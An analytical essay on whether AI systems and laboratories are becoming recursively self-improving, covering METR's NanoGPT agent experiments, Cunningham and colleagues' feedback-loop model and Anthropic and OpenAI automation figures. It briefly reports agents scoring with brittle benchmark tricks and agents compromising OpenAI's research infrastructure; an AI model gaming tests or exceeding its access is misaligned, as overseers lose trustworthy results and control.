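Later systems concentrate on that ability. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by estimating how productive an agent's whole line of descendants will be, because an agent with a high score may leave poor descendants. The survey also covers Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a problem. A third system, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, changes the tests along with the agents.

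### Improving the part that makes improvements

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the fact that fixing other people's code and modifying its own require similar skills. *Hyperagents* gives poetry as a case where the skills differ, since an agent that writes better poems isn't necessarily better at rewriting its own program. The earlier Darwin Gödel Machine also uses a fixed procedure to decide what each agent should try to improve.

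A hyperagent can rewrite the procedure it uses to improve itself. One part does the task, and another can edit both parts. The language model and the tests stay fixed, as does the method for choosing which earlier versions to modify in the main experiments. Hyperagents improved about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine on coding, and did better than it at predicting which research papers reviewers would accept and at designing reward functions for training robots.

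Some of the changes the hyperagents made, such as adding a lasting memory and a record of how earlier versions performed, would help with almost any improvement task. Zhang and colleagues tested this by moving hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robotics to a new job, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The transferred hyperagents were still effective at producing better agents for the new job. Nearly all of the benefit came from the part that proposes changes, rather than the part that had done the earlier jobs.

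This comparison of an evolved improver with its starting point is stronger evidence of a recursive gain than a rising benchmark score, but it doesn't show that every generation was better at making improvements than the last. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

### Faster training for AI models

A better scaffold leaves the underlying model unchanged, so some researchers have used AI to improve training itself. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, uses Gemini language models to propose changes to a program. An automatic test scores each version, and the best ones become starting points for further changes. Gemini's training uses kernels, small programs that each carry out one heavy calculation on a chip. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) reports that AlphaEvolve made an important one 23% faster.

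AlphaEvolve was therefore speeding up the training of the kind of model it runs on. Google reported that this cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, which implies that the kernel took up only about a twentieth of that time. If Google used the saving for 1% more training, the next model's time horizon would grow by less than half a percent, based on the relation that Whitfill and colleagues measured. These figures cover a single round, and the loop would accelerate only if the next Gemini found a larger saving for the same effort.

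In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent edit the training code of a small language model for about two days. It tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%. Karpathy said the improvements were real and he had not found them himself, but he didn't consider them groundbreaking research. The agent improved a much smaller model than the one it ran on, so its work did not improve the agent itself.

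The NanoGPT speedrun shows how much progress many people have made on a similar problem. Contestants train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as they can on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Because the chips and the target never change, faster times must come from better methods. METR (2026) classified the 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. The official history lists AI agents as contributors to four of the records, each alongside a human.

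The agents' contributions were modest. One agent made training about 1.2% faster and another about 0.9%. A third, called Station, found that one of the software's settings had no effect, a bug that people had missed for months. By comparison, Muon, a new training method invented by people, cut the time by 21%, and developers later used it to train much larger models. METR considered none of the agents' ideas deep, but noted that four records are too few to show that agents' ideas are shallower than people's, since many recent human records were similar. The history doesn't record how many attempts failed or how much computing power the agents used.

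### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR ran its own agents on the speedrun to compare their costs with those of human researchers (METR 2026). It defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the researchers on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

METR estimated that a 1% speed-up took about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500, based on interviews with two leading contributors and estimates by a language model. This cost stayed roughly constant while the record fell from three minutes to a minute and a half. A constant cost would make β close to zero in the research equation, which is unusually favourable to continued progress. METR doubts that the cost would stay constant over a wider range, and its estimates leave out earlier research that contributors built on.

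METR then gave six AI models the code from record 78, set in March 2026 with a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each agent had 32 H100 chips and could spend up to $10,000 over five days on its own running costs and experiments. METR reran the promising solutions more than 40 times because small timing differences can look like progress.

Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, found no speed-up. The other four had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved the largest speed-up, about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 reached about 1%. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted changes that accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The rest included brittle tricks, such as freezing part of the network just before training reached the target.

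The horizon depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work.

| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

For Claude Opus 4.8, the horizon in the last row is more than four times the one above it, but the speed-up at which the agent matches people rises only from about 1.3% to 1.4%. The dollar figure is therefore uncertain, but the agent's total speed-up is small under all of these assumptions.

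The agents also worked very differently from people. Experiments took up 70 to 90% of most agents' spending, and GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variations, mostly of the same few settings. The two human contributors had set 25 records in total, and each had spent about $3,000 to $4,000 on computing power for all of theirs. One of them told METR that ideas were the bottleneck. METR thinks its set-up encouraged waste by giving agents constant access to so many chips. It thinks a more efficient set-up would have made the same improvements cheaper but probably wouldn't have led to much larger ones.

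The NanoGPT model is far smaller than the models that ran these agents, so the agents in this experiment were not improving themselves either. The experiment does show that newer models can find improvements where GPT-5 found none, and Anthropic has reported a similar trend in training-code speed-ups across generations of Claude. Using those improvements to build a better Claude or GPT would be a further step.

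### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty explain the early gains by comparing the possible improvements to a program with apples on a tree. A person can eventually reach all of them, while an agent can reach only the low ones but picks those more cheaply. Let λ be the share within the agent's reach, x_H and x_A the spending on people and agents, and r_H and r_A the rates at which they find apples. Then:

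share remaining = λe^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H·x_H)

Both people and agents reduce the first term, which covers the low apples. Only people reduce the second.

Suppose the agent can find 40% of the improvements, and finds them five times as fast as people for the same money. If $10,000 of human work would find 63% of all the improvements, the model gives these results for people alone and for agents alone.

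| Spending | Found by the agent | Found by people |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 16% | 10% |
| $2,500 | 29% | 22% |
| $5,000 | 37% | 39% |
| $10,000 | 40% | 63% |
| $20,000 | 40% | 86% |

The expenditure horizon here is about $4,400. Spending that much on the agent would still be a mistake, because the last few hundred dollars achieve very little. The cheapest plan is to spend about $2,000 on the agent and everything after that on people. At the switch, the agent has found a quarter of the improvements, which would have cost about $2,900 with people alone. This saves about $900 once, and progress then continues at the human rate. A second run of the same agent adds little because the first has already found most of the easy improvements.

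The model fits the experiments fairly well. Karpathy's agent found an 11% improvement in code that one expert had tuned, while METR's agents found at most about 1.5% in code that dozens of contributors and a few AI agents had already improved. The two percentages measure slightly different things, but the model does predict smaller gains in code that has already been improved more. It also predicts that METR's curves would rise quickly and then flatten, as they do.

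The simplified model treats each improvement as independent, although one discovery often makes others possible. It also leaves out people who use AI as an assistant. People and agents working together might find improvements that neither would find alone.

A better model can find improvements its predecessor could not, so each new generation could bring another burst of progress. If the agents are improving AI itself, those improvements also help determine how many more the next agent can find. Suppose a new agent finds 10 improvements that its predecessor could not, and these let the next one find 5 more, then 2.5, and so on. The total approaches 20. If the numbers instead go 10, 12, 14.4 and so on, each generation adds more than the last. According to Cunningham and Shetty, explosive growth requires each doubling of the agents' METR time horizon to improve their research enough to produce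 more than one doubling in the next generation.

In this model, every agent with a fixed reach eventually plateaus, even one in a lineage that is about to take off. A plateau in an experiment with a frozen AI model is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if the AI model could improve too.

### A test for recursive gains

In *From Grind to Grasp*, Sunehag (2026) proposes a test for recursive self-improvement that applies to a whole lineage of systems. A system must help to produce its successor, and the successor must then be able to make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same work. This must happen repeatedly along the lineage, with the same evaluator and the same rules for counting work.

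The test compares further improvements because a fixed target can be misleading. An agent that starts at 45% on a benchmark will usually reach 50% with less work than one that starts at 20%, even if it is no better at improving itself. The test also requires evidence that the earlier system helped produce its successor. If researchers could get the same successor without that help, the gain would be due to them.

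In the Gentle history, once AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling takes fewer chip-hours than the last, so Gentle passes the test. The Steep history fails, even though its systems also become more capable every time.

The work needed for an improvement of a fixed size can't keep falling forever. If the first improvement takes 1,000 computing steps, the number of steps can fall at most 999 times before it reaches one. In a longer sequence, the improvements would eventually have to get larger instead of taking fewer steps.

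Sunehag also counts human and machine work separately. Suppose one improvement takes 100 hours of human work and 1,000 chip-hours, and the next takes 20 human hours and 5,000 chip-hours. If people were the bottleneck, progress would speed up, but the machines' work would have become less efficient. An experiment on a single system should keep human work at zero or at least constant, so that more human help isn't mistaken for self-improvement.

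None of the experiments passes the full test. AlphaGo Zero needed more training for each further gain. The control experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine suggests that its agents became better improvers, but it doesn't show how many resources equal gains required along the lineage. The transfer experiment with hyperagents comes closest, since an evolved improver was more useful than the original, but it includes only one such comparison.

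### Two readings of the plateaus

The plateaus may reflect a general limit on self-improvement. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang compare this limit to an idea of the mathematician John von Neumann, who thought that machines below some critical level of complexity would build simpler machines, while those above it could build more complex ones in a process that could become explosive. The researchers hypothesize that an AI crosses a similar threshold when it can simulate its own workings well enough to predict the effect of changing them. They find no evidence that current language models can do this.

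The failures of unaided self-correction support this view. A system that can't tell whether a change has helped will accept bad changes and miss good ones. Most of the successful experiments in this section relied on people for a reliable signal, such as the rules of Go, an answer key or a stopwatch. The self-rewarding models improved using their own grades, although such methods soon levelled off. But the threshold is an analogy, and Zhang, Yuan and Zhang accept that the mathematics alone does not show that current models fall below it. Software developers also improve programs by testing them, though they can't simulate their own brains.

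The results may instead reflect how the experiments were designed. Most of the work on agents kept the underlying model frozen, which the Darwin Gödel Machine paper names as a limit on its system. The Claude 3.7 result supports this view, because changing the model raised the evolved agent's score by about 10 points without further evolution. The paper suggests letting a future version rewrite its own training script, which was left out partly because training a language model takes so much computing power.

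Small budgets are a less convincing explanation. One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks, and METR's agents had at most $10,000, far less than a large laboratory could spend. But for the newer agents in METR's test, each doubling of spending added a roughly similar speed-up. If that pattern held, raising the budget from $10,000 to $10 million would add only about as much speed-up as raising it from $10 to $10,000 did. A larger budget might matter more if it paid for retraining the model.

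Narrow scoring could distort the results in either direction. A test that rewards only quick, measurable gains can lead a system to discard an idea that would help several generations later. It can also reward tricks that work only on that test. Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI might improve rapidly at optimising AI research benchmarks without improving at a broader range of useful work. A self-improving system's scores on its own benchmark could therefore rise rapidly while it remained unable to do the rest of AI research.

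The NanoGPT results count somewhat against both readings. People had been improving the code with a steady amount of effort up to the point where the agents started, so improvements were probably still available when the agents' progress flattened, which suggests a limit in the agents. But newer models had a higher limit, which is hard to explain with a fixed barrier for all models. The apple-picking model can explain both facts, and it leaves open whether the next generation would gain more or less than the last. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) likewise say in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond human level, that nobody knows at what point obstacles will slow automated AI research.

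### An experiment that could decide

To decide between the readings, researchers would have to let a system improve its own model for many generations and measure the chip-hours each improvement took, including failed attempts. They could start with an open-weight model small enough to retrain often. The system would have a fixed number of chips and no human help, and it could change its scaffold, training data, training code and weights. Each generation would have to produce a successor that was better by a set amount, such as one that needed 10% less computing power to reach the same level on unseen tasks.

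The total cost would still combine different effects, because later systems may be better researchers but also face harder problems. To separate the two effects, researchers could give early and late systems the same starting points. Here is an invented example for a lineage of four systems, numbered 0 to 3.

| System doing the research | Chip-hours to improve system 0 | Chip-hours to improve system 3 |
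|---|---|---|
| System 0 | 100 | 300 |
| System 3 | 40 | 120 |

System 3 is two and a half times as efficient at research as system 0 on either starting point, but the next improvement is three times as hard to find. System 0 needed 100 chip-hours to improve itself and system 3 needs 120, so progress is slowing even though the system has become much better at research. If system 3 were four times as efficient as system 0, it would need only 75 chip-hours, and progress would be accelerating.

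The researchers would then repeat the experiment, changing one condition at a time. One lineage would keep its original model frozen, another would have ten times the chips, and a third would be given a broader set of tests. Each condition would need several runs because luck can change which improvements a lineage finds first. Ten or more generations would be better than two or three, since a lineage might speed up briefly and then run out of easy gains. The final tests would have to be new to every system, so that a later model couldn't succeed by remembering a published solution.

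If there is a general limit, comparable improvements should take more and more resources in every version of the experiment, including those in which the model retrains itself. If the plateaus occurred because the models were frozen, the resources needed should keep falling in the versions with retraining and rise in the version without it. Researchers would also need to test models of several sizes, because a method that reduces the resources needed to train a small model may not work on a large one.

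## Whether AI laboratories have become self-improving systems

A large AI laboratory already runs a loose version of that experiment. Each generation of its models helps build the next, and the staff record the work. If the laboratory and its models now form one self-improving unit, then the laboratory's progress is evidence about the loop that Good described, and aggregate evidence becomes closer to evidence about a single system.

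### Where the unit ends

Self-improvement is hard to identify in a laboratory because its inputs keep growing. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that staff at frontier laboratories grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, while the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year. That growth alone should produce better models, so a laboratory would show self-sustaining acceleration only if its progress kept speeding up after it stopped hiring people and buying chips.

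Full automation is a different condition. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark define recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and say that Anthropic has not reached that point. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this definition because automation and acceleration can each occur without the other. In the Steep history, progress would slow down even if AI did all the research. A laboratory whose human researchers make every important decision could accelerate if each new model raised their output enough. Most of the figures that laboratories published in 2026 measure automation.

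### Anthropic's measures

Anthropic has released several series that cover more than one date. Its own staff or models produced every number in this table.

| Measure | Earlier value | Latest value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | low single digits, before February 2025 | over 80%, May 2026 |
| Speed-up of code that trains a small model | about 3 times, May 2025 | about 52 times, April 2026 |
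| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | about 26%, November 2025 | 76%, May 2026 |
| Claude's next step beats a researcher's, in sessions that had gone off course | 51%, November 2025 | 64%, April 2026 |
| Research and development work that Claude "leads" | under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |

The first row counts lines of code that Anthropic added to its production systems. The remaining lines include some that other software generated, so people typed less than a fifth of the total. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Favaro and Clark say this increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guesses that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI lets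 people easily produce a lot of code with very little value.

The share of code written by AI would be a poor measure of acceleration even if every line were equally valuable. It can't exceed 100%, so it must eventually stop rising whether research is speeding up or slowing down.

The second row comes from a test that Anthropic repeats with every model it releases. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and tries to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Claude's speed-up rose from 3 to 52 times in eleven months, or about four doublings, but Favaro and Clark warn that its size depends on how much the starting code can be improved. METR's agents gained at most about 1.5% on the NanoGPT code, which dozens of people had already tuned.

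These task gains also come from different models, each of which Anthropic's staff built with more resources than the last. For the gains to be recursive, Claude would have to speed up the training of Claude models, and that speedup would have to help the next version find a larger one.

Research judgement is harder to score. For the fourth row, Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had pursued a detour, showed Claude the work up to then, and asked what it would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, then chose the better step, Claude's or the researcher's. The 64% in that row doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the person had gone wrong. In 127 other moments, when the person's next step had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the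 time.

Anthropic also had a group of Claude agents run a research project on an open problem in AI safety, how to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, at a computing cost of about $18,000. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method also did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

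### The R&D Automation Index

The last row of the table comes from the R&D Automation Index, which Anthropic introduced in September 2026. The index uses Epoch AI's scale from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AI at AL3 "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. By August, Claude led 26% of the work that Anthropic measured and operated at AL3 or above in more than 90% of it. It had not reached AL5 in any of that work.

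*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic measured the automation of its internal work. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026, including Slack messages, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how automated they were.

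The same family of models that does the work also rates it, so the ratings need an outside check, especially at the boundary between AL3 and AL4. At least 64% of the work is rated AL3, so a slightly looser reading of "close direction" could move much of it into the leading category. The index also measures the share of the work, but estimating acceleration requires knowing how much AI raises total research output. An AI could lead a quarter of the tasks in a laboratory and save little time if the remaining tasks determined when each project finished.

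### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", a target it had set the previous autumn. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a system that completes clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

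By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting a workday as eight hours. Before June, the agents had run for less total time than the humans worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and the heaviest-using tenth used more than $7,000.

eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the ratio shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, rather than how many researchers they can replace. It therefore doesn't mean that the workforce has quadrupled. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a full workday to the count. People also had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote.

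OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since January 2025, when its records begin. The company's computing power had also grown significantly, so agents were not the only possible cause. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than these measures suggest, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' time and become the bottleneck.

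Events in the summer of 2026 also showed how much of OpenAI's loop still depended on its managers' decisions. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. In August it restricted work on its Astra model, and the chips allocated to models of that class fell by 59% within a week. Researchers moved much of the capacity to other models, offsetting about 85% of the reduction. Anyone who describes the laboratory as one self-improving unit therefore has to include the people who can stop the loop or redirect its chips.

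### How much faster research is going

The best-known estimate of AI's total effect on a laboratory comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 people in Anthropic's research teams. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Favaro and Clark expect the true gain to be somewhat lower. Many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question, and METR has found that developers' estimates of this kind can be too high.

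Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a much lower, independent guess. It puts the gain as equivalent to speeding up the human staff about 1.55-fold, or 1.75-fold for research engineering alone. The author has low confidence in these numbers, but thinks that employees who have considered the matter in detail would choose a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. A METR survey of technical workers that Cunningham and colleagues cite found self-reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold.

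Part of the difference may come from work that nobody would have done without AI. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one class of errors, and the engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic is unlikely to have assigned someone to it for that long, so counting it as four years of saved labour would overstate how much the next model benefited. The poll asked about projects that people would have done anyway, in order to exclude such work, but respondents may not have separated the two.

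Even a real fourfold gain in output would not make models improve four times as fast. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, judges that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress by much. The LessWrong post *over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos* differs on the same period, estimating that with Mythos Preview, Anthropic made about as much progress in two months as would normally take half a year. It asks whether this was the start of a faster trend. One model isn't enough to tell, since a single large training run might produce a jump of the same size.

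METR found that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. This finding covers a longer period and is the strongest evidence so far that progress in a laboratory as a whole has accelerated. AI may have contributed, but so may new methods, more staff and more experiments, and a rate that has roughly doubled once could stay at the new level. Naam's figures on real research tasks are evidence against acceleration.

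Forecasters had considered a larger change unlikely. In a METR study from August 2025, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%.

### Once around the loop

Cunningham and colleagues turn the question of acceleration into a condition that laboratories could test:

r × (rise in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points per unit of efficiency) > 1

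Here r is the return to research effort, and a unit of efficiency is a rise of 1 in its natural logarithm, or about a 2.7-fold increase. Better algorithms raise the model's score, a better model adds to research effort, and the additional effort improves the algorithms further. The condition for accelerating growth is that each improvement in the algorithms leads to a larger one.

They set r at about 1 because pretraining efficiency and research effort have each grown about threefold a year. Effort combines researchers, computing power for experiments, and computing power for running AI agents, each weighted by its share of spending. The laboratories have not published those shares, but researchers and chips grew at roughly the same rate, so the weights hardly matter as long as spending on agents is small.

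The third term, 6.5, is the slope of a line that relates models' ECI scores to the logarithm of their training compute. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms raise the score as much as an equal proportional increase in training compute. Doubling algorithmic efficiency then adds 6.5 × ln 2, or about 4.5 points. If r is 1, growth accelerates only if those 4.5 points at least double research effort, or about 15% per point. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

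To estimate the actual gain per point, Cunningham and colleagues start from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its first coding agent. Studies at that time did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If research productivity rose fourfold between the two releases, the gain per point is ln 4 / 16, or about 9%. Productivity would have had to rise nearly 12-fold to reach the threshold on average. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress was probably not accelerating by itself over this period.

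Only the 9% comes from inside one laboratory, and it combines data on two models. The employees polled were describing Mythos Preview, but the 16 points are Opus 4.8's lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If Mythos Preview's lead were only 12 points, for example, the gain would be nearly 12% per point. Both r and the 6.5 figure describe the whole field, since they depend on global chip numbers, average growth in efficiency, and models from many developers. The calculation therefore applies to Anthropic only if improving its algorithms gets harder at the typical rate and its models gain as much from better algorithms as other companies' models do.

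### How firm the result is

The fourfold figure probably makes the loop look too strong. It is an overestimate, and it measures only the output of people, while research also needs experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If staff have a weight of one third in research effort, a fourfold rise in their output increases total effort only 1.6-fold. The table shows how this changes the gain per ECI point, for the Anthropic poll and for the lower guess from Redwood Research.

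| Rise in staff output | Gain per point if staff are the only input | Gain per point if staff have a weight of one third |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 8.7% | 2.9% |
| 1.55-fold | 2.7% | 0.9% |

All four values are below 15%, and three of them are far below it.

The value of r could shift the result the other way. The estimate of threefold growth in efficiency covers only pretraining, and the paper's estimate for the whole development process is tenfold a year. The next table shows how the threshold depends on the growth rates.

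| Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | r | Gain per point needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 2.1 | 7% |
| 3-fold | 6-fold | 0.6 | 25% |

If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the 9% gain would already be enough for acceleration. But tenfold growth and a slope of 6.5 are hard to reconcile with the scores. Together they imply that efficiency adds 15 points a year and that four- to fivefold growth in training compute adds another 9 or 10, yet the best score has risen by only 14 or 15 points a year in total. Either efficiency grows more slowly, or the slope is below 6.5, or much of the progress doesn't affect the ECI. A lower slope would raise the threshold for acceleration again.

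The last row of the table may become more realistic. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If agents become a large part of research spending, total effort will grow faster than threefold a year, and r will be below 1 unless efficiency also grows faster.

The calculation also treats better algorithms like more computing power, although some gains appear only at larger scale. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have looked for methods that suit large training runs because they expected more chips every year. An AI that had to improve itself on a fixed number of chips would have a reason to look for methods that work well with that number.

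### Why the loop may be getting stronger

An average over 16 points can hide a recent change. Suppose that the first 10 points made researchers 1.5 times as productive, and the next 6 made them four times as productive as at the start. Growth would still average 9% per point, but it would have been about 4% per point in the first stretch and 16% in the second. In this example, the laboratory would have crossed the threshold partway through the period without the average showing it.

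Cunningham and colleagues expect roughly this pattern, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which could do almost nothing useful in a laboratory. They also point to Claude's better choices in research sessions and to OpenAI's growing use of agents. None of this directly measures the gain per point, and heavier use of agents could partly reflect their low cost. But a rising gain is plausible, because an AI that can finish a task without help removes a person from the process, which earlier models could not do.

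A second loop could also help, in which a laboratory uses AI to reduce the cost of running AI and then runs more agents on the same chips. This loop adds to the first, so progress could accelerate even if neither loop was strong enough alone. The METR experiment on NanoGPT suggests that the second loop is still weak, because agents given larger budgets soon stopped finding worthwhile improvements.

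Favaro and Clark make the stronger claim that even if Claude never learns to choose good research directions, the evidence implies "compounding acceleration", because people would spend their time on the few percent of the work that sets direction while Claude did the rest. This would make research much faster, but the speedup need not compound, because of the bottlenecks Thorstad describes. If people's share is 5% of the original work and takes as long as before, research becomes at most 20 times as fast.

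They accept that such bottlenecks exist, and report that human code review became one at Anthropic after Claude began to write so much of the code. The company now uses Claude as a reviewer too. In a retrospective test, this automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the company's website. A bottleneck can therefore move or shrink, but removing people from the process is not yet simple, because the automated review would have missed the other two thirds of those bugs.

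### If the laboratory's revenue counts as part of it

The condition so far leaves out revenue. A better AI model brings in more customers, and their payments can buy more chips, which make the next AI model better. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in a wider version of their model, where it can apply to the whole economy or to one company. They have not yet estimated the loop's strength, but their figures allow a rough calculation.

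Revenue at AI companies has grown about threefold a year while the best ECI score has risen by about 15 points a year, so revenue has grown about 7% per point. If the companies spent all the additional money on training compute, revenue would need to grow about 15% per point to sustain acceleration without any help from AI research. The revenue loop therefore has about half the necessary strength. The research loop has slightly more than half if the fourfold figure is correct. In the wider model the two strengths add up, which would put a company that spent its additional revenue this way close to the threshold, even without spending any of it on additional experiments.

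Both halves of this calculation are probably too generous. Revenue also rises when more customers adopt existing models, even without a gain in ECI, and chip prices would rise if every laboratory spent more at once. Laboratories have also paid for most of their growth with outside investment rather than revenue. The calculation does show how a company might accelerate even if its models could not do so on a fixed stock of chips. But the accelerating unit would then include customers, investors and chip factories. Evidence of such acceleration would again concern an industry, and we could infer little from it about a single system.

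### Narrow and broad acceleration

AI could also improve rapidly at AI research without improving as quickly at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues divide capability into a narrow part, which helps find better algorithms, and a broad part, which determines how useful AI is in the wider economy. Only the narrow part feeds back into research, so whether algorithmic progress accelerates doesn't depend on the broad part.

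Suppose algorithmic progress accelerates, so that three successive doublings of efficiency take 12, 9 and 6.75 months. If each doubling adds 4 points of broad capability, broad progress also speeds up, from 0.33 points a month to 0.59. If the doublings add 4, 2.4 and 1.4 points, broad progress slows from 0.33 points a month to about 0.2, and the laboratory's customers would see slower improvement even though its algorithms were improving faster.

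Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term. It would probably centre on tasks whose results a computer can check easily, such as programming, games and much of mathematics. Computers already outperform people on many well-defined optimisation problems, while other abilities may depend on data that faster algorithms can't supply. Anthropic's results fit this pattern so far. In a timed test, Claude made training code run 52 times as fast, but its suggestions rarely improved on a researcher's decision that was already good.

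A narrow acceleration might also end quickly. If training has two stages that take 50 chip-hours each, and AI repeatedly halves the chip-hours that one of them needs, the total falls from 100 chip-hours to 75, 62.5 and 56.25, but never below 50. Some improvements also have a low limit. If a program uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed, it can run at most twice as fast on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues call a short-lived acceleration of this kind a "growth spurt". During one, a laboratory could meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, and its early data would look the same as data from the start of an explosion.

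Favaro and Clark acknowledge that the division between narrow and broad capability is a simplification. A system that only searched for better benchmark scores might find a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything. They add that AI has advanced seldom through sudden insights and mostly through scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, which they see as the kind of work Claude does best. They also suspect that research taste is one more ability that models will lack for a time and then acquire. The rise from 51% to 64% in the test of research decisions fits that view, but the test covered only short-term choices within projects that people had selected.

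### What laboratories could publish

The laboratories hold most of the missing data. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that evidence about the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies. It says this evidence is not enough to forecast how automation will develop, and that extreme cases of an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. Cunningham and colleagues list the data that would help most.

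| Unknown | What a laboratory could release |
|---|---|
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | The training compute of each model since 2024, with its test scores |
| Growth in research effort | Yearly spending on researchers, experiments and AI agents |
| How far people can replace chips | Managers' estimates of progress with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both |
| AI's direct contribution | The share of technical advances that AI produced |
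| Gain in research per ECI point | Controlled comparisons of researchers with better and worse models |

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose a related set of measures. One is the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as chips, instead of staff. That share should rise if AI agents take over work from people, although it would also rise if a laboratory bought more chips for experiments. The researchers also ask whether automation speeds up capabilities work more than safety work, and whether human oversight can keep up.

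The last item in the table matters most because the gain per point is the input nobody has measured. A laboratory could measure it by giving a new model to half of its research teams, chosen at random, while the other half kept the old one. Every team would have the same number of people and chips. If the new model scored 4 points higher and its users found 30% more useful improvements, the gain would be about 6.6% per point, well below the threshold. If they found 90% more, it would be 16%. The trial would measure the effect on completed research, so nobody would have to guess how much weight to give staff. It would have to last long enough for the teams to test their improvements on large models, since a method that looks good in a small experiment may not help the next frontier model.

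Outside observers would need to check the results. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic plans to keep publishing its automation measures. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company also intends to let evaluators from several organisations work inside it, with access to data and systems comparable to that of its employees. They could verify which teams had used which model and count both failed and successful experiments.

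One trial would measure only the current strength of the loop. Genewein and colleagues argue that tracking indicators of automated research takes modest effort and might greatly improve forecasts. The gain per ECI point is a good candidate for regular publication. If a laboratory repeated the trial and updated its figures for r and the slope with each major model, people outside could see whether the loop was approaching the threshold, had crossed it, or was weakening as the easier improvements ran out.
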